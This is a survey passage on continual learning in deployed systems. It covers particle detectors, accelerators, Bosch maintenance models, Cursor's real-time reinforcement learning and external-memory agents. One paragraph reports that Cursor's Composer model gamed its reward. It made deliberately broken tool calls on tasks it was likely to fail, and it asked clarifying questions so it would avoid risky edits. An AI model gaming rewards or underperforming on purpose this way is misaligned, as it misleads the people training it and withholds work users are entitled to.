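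Computation is a much tighter limit inside particle detectors. *Embedded Continual Learning for High-Energy Physics* (2024) argues that current offline training methods can't be applied directly on the processors beside a detector, because training takes a lot of computation and the timing requirements are strict. It therefore explores alternatives to ordinary backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in a backward pass. This supports the view that computation keeps continual learning out of some real-time systems. But replay normally uses backpropagation too, and on more examples, so the problem isn't specific to weight penalties or parameter isolation.

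### What the accelerator ratings rest on

The accelerator review includes a guide to choosing a method. The table gives its ratings for the methods discussed here.

| | Experience replay | Parameter isolation | Weight and output penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no forgetting | Yes | Yes | No |
| Needs old data | Yes | No | No |
| Suits small new datasets | Yes | No | Yes |
| Needs task boundaries | No | Yes | No |
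| Low latency | No | No | Yes |

This reverses the common claim that penalties are too slow. But the review gives no timings for any of these methods, and no figure for the overhead it says penalties can add. It argues against replay in beam-fault prediction mainly because old data must be stored and moved. The computers powerful enough to process that data are usually outside the accelerator's own network, so replay requires a transfer that a penalty avoids.

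The timings on Gemma support the low-latency rating for EWC when the anchor fits in fast memory and contradict it when it doesn't. The rating for isolation is harder to defend because masks and adapters need so little computation. The guide's claim that isolation depends on task boundaries is better supported, but the guide understates the same dependence in penalties, since the original versions of EWC and SI also need boundaries.

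The review's recommendations vary with the application. For predicting beam faults, it suggests combining penalties with meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly from a few examples. Some forgetting is acceptable in this case, according to the review, because unrecorded drift may already have made the old data obsolete. For tuning the accelerator's settings, the review recommends replay if the system selects the stored examples well. Replay is also its first choice for models that simulate the accelerator offline, where speed matters less and users want to reproduce old results. Progressive networks could add capacity if such a model runs out.

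One particle accelerator application doesn't need protection against forgetting. Its model helps to keep the beam the right size as other devices along the beamline move. Whenever conditions change, the system fine-tunes the same base model to the new conditions, and it doesn't need to retain what it learned about the previous ones.

### A growing product range at Bosch

Retaining old knowledge matters more in factories, because old products often stay in production when new ones arrive. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studies this domain-incremental problem with Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations over five years. Bosch's machines generate so much sensor data that keeping all of it and repeatedly retraining is often infeasible.

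The study compared continual learning methods with fine-tuning, domain adaptation (which adjusts a model to a new kind of input), online learning and a separate model for each configuration. Continual learning predicted better and lowered cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to these baselines. That figure is for continual learning methods as a group, so it isn't evidence for penalties, isolation or replay individually. Feuerriegel also combined continual learning with robust optimization, which looks for choices that still work under unfavourable conditions, and this may account for part of the saving.

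Using a separate model for each configuration is the most complete form of parameter isolation. It did worse than using one shared model, plausibly because a new configuration starts with little data and can benefit from what a shared model has learned from the others. An isolation method that lets new parameters build on old ones might not have this weakness.

Speed is very unlikely to have decided the result. The twenty-five configurations arrived over five years, or about one every ten weeks. If the model only needs updating when a configuration arrives, even PackNet's retraining after each task would easily fit in that time.

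Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026), in *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, also worked with Bosch, and the family of their method is clear. ReCL is a form of replay that stores no examples. It reconstructs approximate training data from the network's own weights, then mixes the results with the new data. An earlier version of the paper, *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2024), explains why this is possible. Gradient training tends to push some networks towards solutions that separate the classes by the widest margin. At such a solution, the weights are approximately a combination of the network's gradients on its training examples,

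θ ≈ Σ c_i ∇_θ f(θ; x_i),

where f is the network's output and the c_i are coefficients. ReCL starts with random inputs x_i and adjusts them until the two sides roughly match.

For example, in a linear model f = θ · x, the gradient with respect to the weights is the input x. Suppose the model learns from the single example x = (3, 4), and training finds the smallest weights that give an output of 1, which are θ = (0.12, 0.16). Dividing these weights by their squared length, 0.04, recovers (3, 4) exactly. When a deep network has trained on thousands of examples, they can't be recovered this directly, so ReCL has to search for them, which adds computation whenever a new task arrives.

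Janetzky and colleagues report large gains with ReCL on public image benchmarks, a public industrial dataset and data from a precision-machining process at Bosch. ReCL can also run on top of a penalty or another continual learning method. But if the weights allow a close reconstruction of the training examples, deleting the original files for privacy reasons may not remove the information.

Other industrial work combines families of methods or uses only part of one. Risca, Lourenço and Marreiros (2025), in *Continual learning for rotating machinery fault diagnosis*, combine separate classifiers for different operating conditions with replay. *Adaptive Unknown Fault Detection and Few-Shot Continual Learning for Condition Monitoring* (2026) describes a welding monitor that uses freezing, a technique from parameter isolation. When the monitor encounters a new kind of fault, the system adds an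 output for it and trains only a selected set of weights. The paper describes this as suitable for real-time monitoring because it reduces the resources needed for retraining. However, the update can't begin until the new fault has a label.

Commercial tools are harder to classify. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reports that MVTec Software, which sells image-analysis software to factories, has developed a feature that adapts to changing production environments. That description would fit any of the three families.

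### One model for many users

A company that serves millions of people with one set of weights can't update the model for some of them without affecting the rest. A weight penalty can easily fail to protect behavior that only a minority of users rely on. Suppose a weight has a Fisher score of 8 on the requests of 1% of users and 0 on everyone else's. Its average score is 0.08, so the penalty protects it a hundredth as strongly as one computed from those users' requests alone. A random replay buffer has a similar bias, since only about 1% of its examples would come from those users.

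With parameter isolation, the company could give each group its own adapter. Each adapter is 0.8% of the model's size, so 125 of them would take as much storage as the model itself. The company also couldn't merge all the adapters into the shared weights, because each group needs a different result.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published an unusually detailed account of updating a shared model. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company trains its coding model, Composer, by reinforcement learning on real use. Each cycle runs as follows:

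1. The current version of the model serves users, and the company collects billions of tokens from their interactions.
2. Software turns the users' responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
4. The new version runs through a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to catch significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, the company releases it.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. This is fast for a commercial model, but much slower than updating after every batch. A penalty that slowed training by 6%, as EWC did on Gemma, would add 18 minutes to the cycle even if training took up all five hours. The anchor would be a bigger concern, because every weight is trainable.

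That calculation concerns feasibility and does not describe Composer. Jackson and colleagues name no method for preventing forgetting, so their account isn't evidence that Cursor uses a penalty, isolation or replay. They want fresh data because training works best when the interactions come from the same version of the model that is learning. Older interactions would make training harder and increase the risk of over-optimizing some behaviours. Simple replay of past sessions would have the same problems.

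The company also ran A/B tests, which give different versions to different users. For Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. These figures measure usefulness on current requests, so they would reflect the loss of an old ability only if enough people still needed it.

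Frequent updates also led Cursor's Composer model to exploit flaws in its reward. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. The model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a bad reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it couldn't be marked down for code it hadn't written. Cursor began counting the broken calls as failures and changed the reward to stop the decline in editing. A retention penalty doesn't distinguish good behaviour from bad, so it could have helped to preserve these habits.

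### Keeping new knowledge outside the weights

A system can also keep its weights fixed and store new information in an external memory, which the model reads when it answers. Gao and colleagues point out that updating a memory need not change any parameters. Storing new information this way can't overwrite what the weights already encode, and an operator can correct or delete a single entry without retraining.

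*SuSi-RAG* (2026) describes such a system, which ran for eight months on an active Bosch production line. It answers maintenance questions by searching a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts) built from past maintenance records. By April 2026 it had given 10,664 answers. Users flagged 529 of them, and maintenance experts confirmed that 400 of these were wrong, an error rate of 3.75%. The true rate could be higher, since users may not notice or report every mistake.

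Feedback also shows the plant's staff where the graph is incomplete. They can see which stations have unprocessed records and which questions match no past problem. The paper describes continuous improvement of the graph but doesn't set a fixed update interval. Staff can fill a gap by adding records, whereas a weight update would need training and a new check for forgetting.

External memory moves computation from training to use. *Holding a Steady Course* (2026) tests KEEL, which lets an AI agent build up knowledge from earlier tasks, check it and apply it to later ones. With the language model Opus 4.6, KEEL raised the share of tasks completed by about 50% in relative terms, but the estimated cost per task rose from $0.19 to $0.80, so each completed task cost about 2.8 times as much. The gains were smaller with GPT-5.6 Sol (6.0 percentage points) and GPT-5.4 (4.2 points). Most of the extra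 cost came from processing more tokens, and better caching could probably remove some of the rest.

Moving knowledge out of the weights doesn't prevent every kind of forgetting either. *ESCROW* (2026) maintains an agent for company workflows by repeatedly revising a bank of material in response to feedback. A revision that fixes one failure can bring back another that an earlier revision had fixed. To guard against this, ESCROW keeps a record of resolved cases and uses it when writing and testing revisions.

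The researchers measured the record's benefit by replaying feedback from a production system in four successive rounds, each covering 15 days and 210 cases. Without the record, the score on historical cases fell from 0.857 to 0.7 by the end. Performance on new cases was about the same with and without it, so the record didn't noticeably hinder learning. This method resembles replay, but the old cases guide revisions to the bank instead of entering a training batch.
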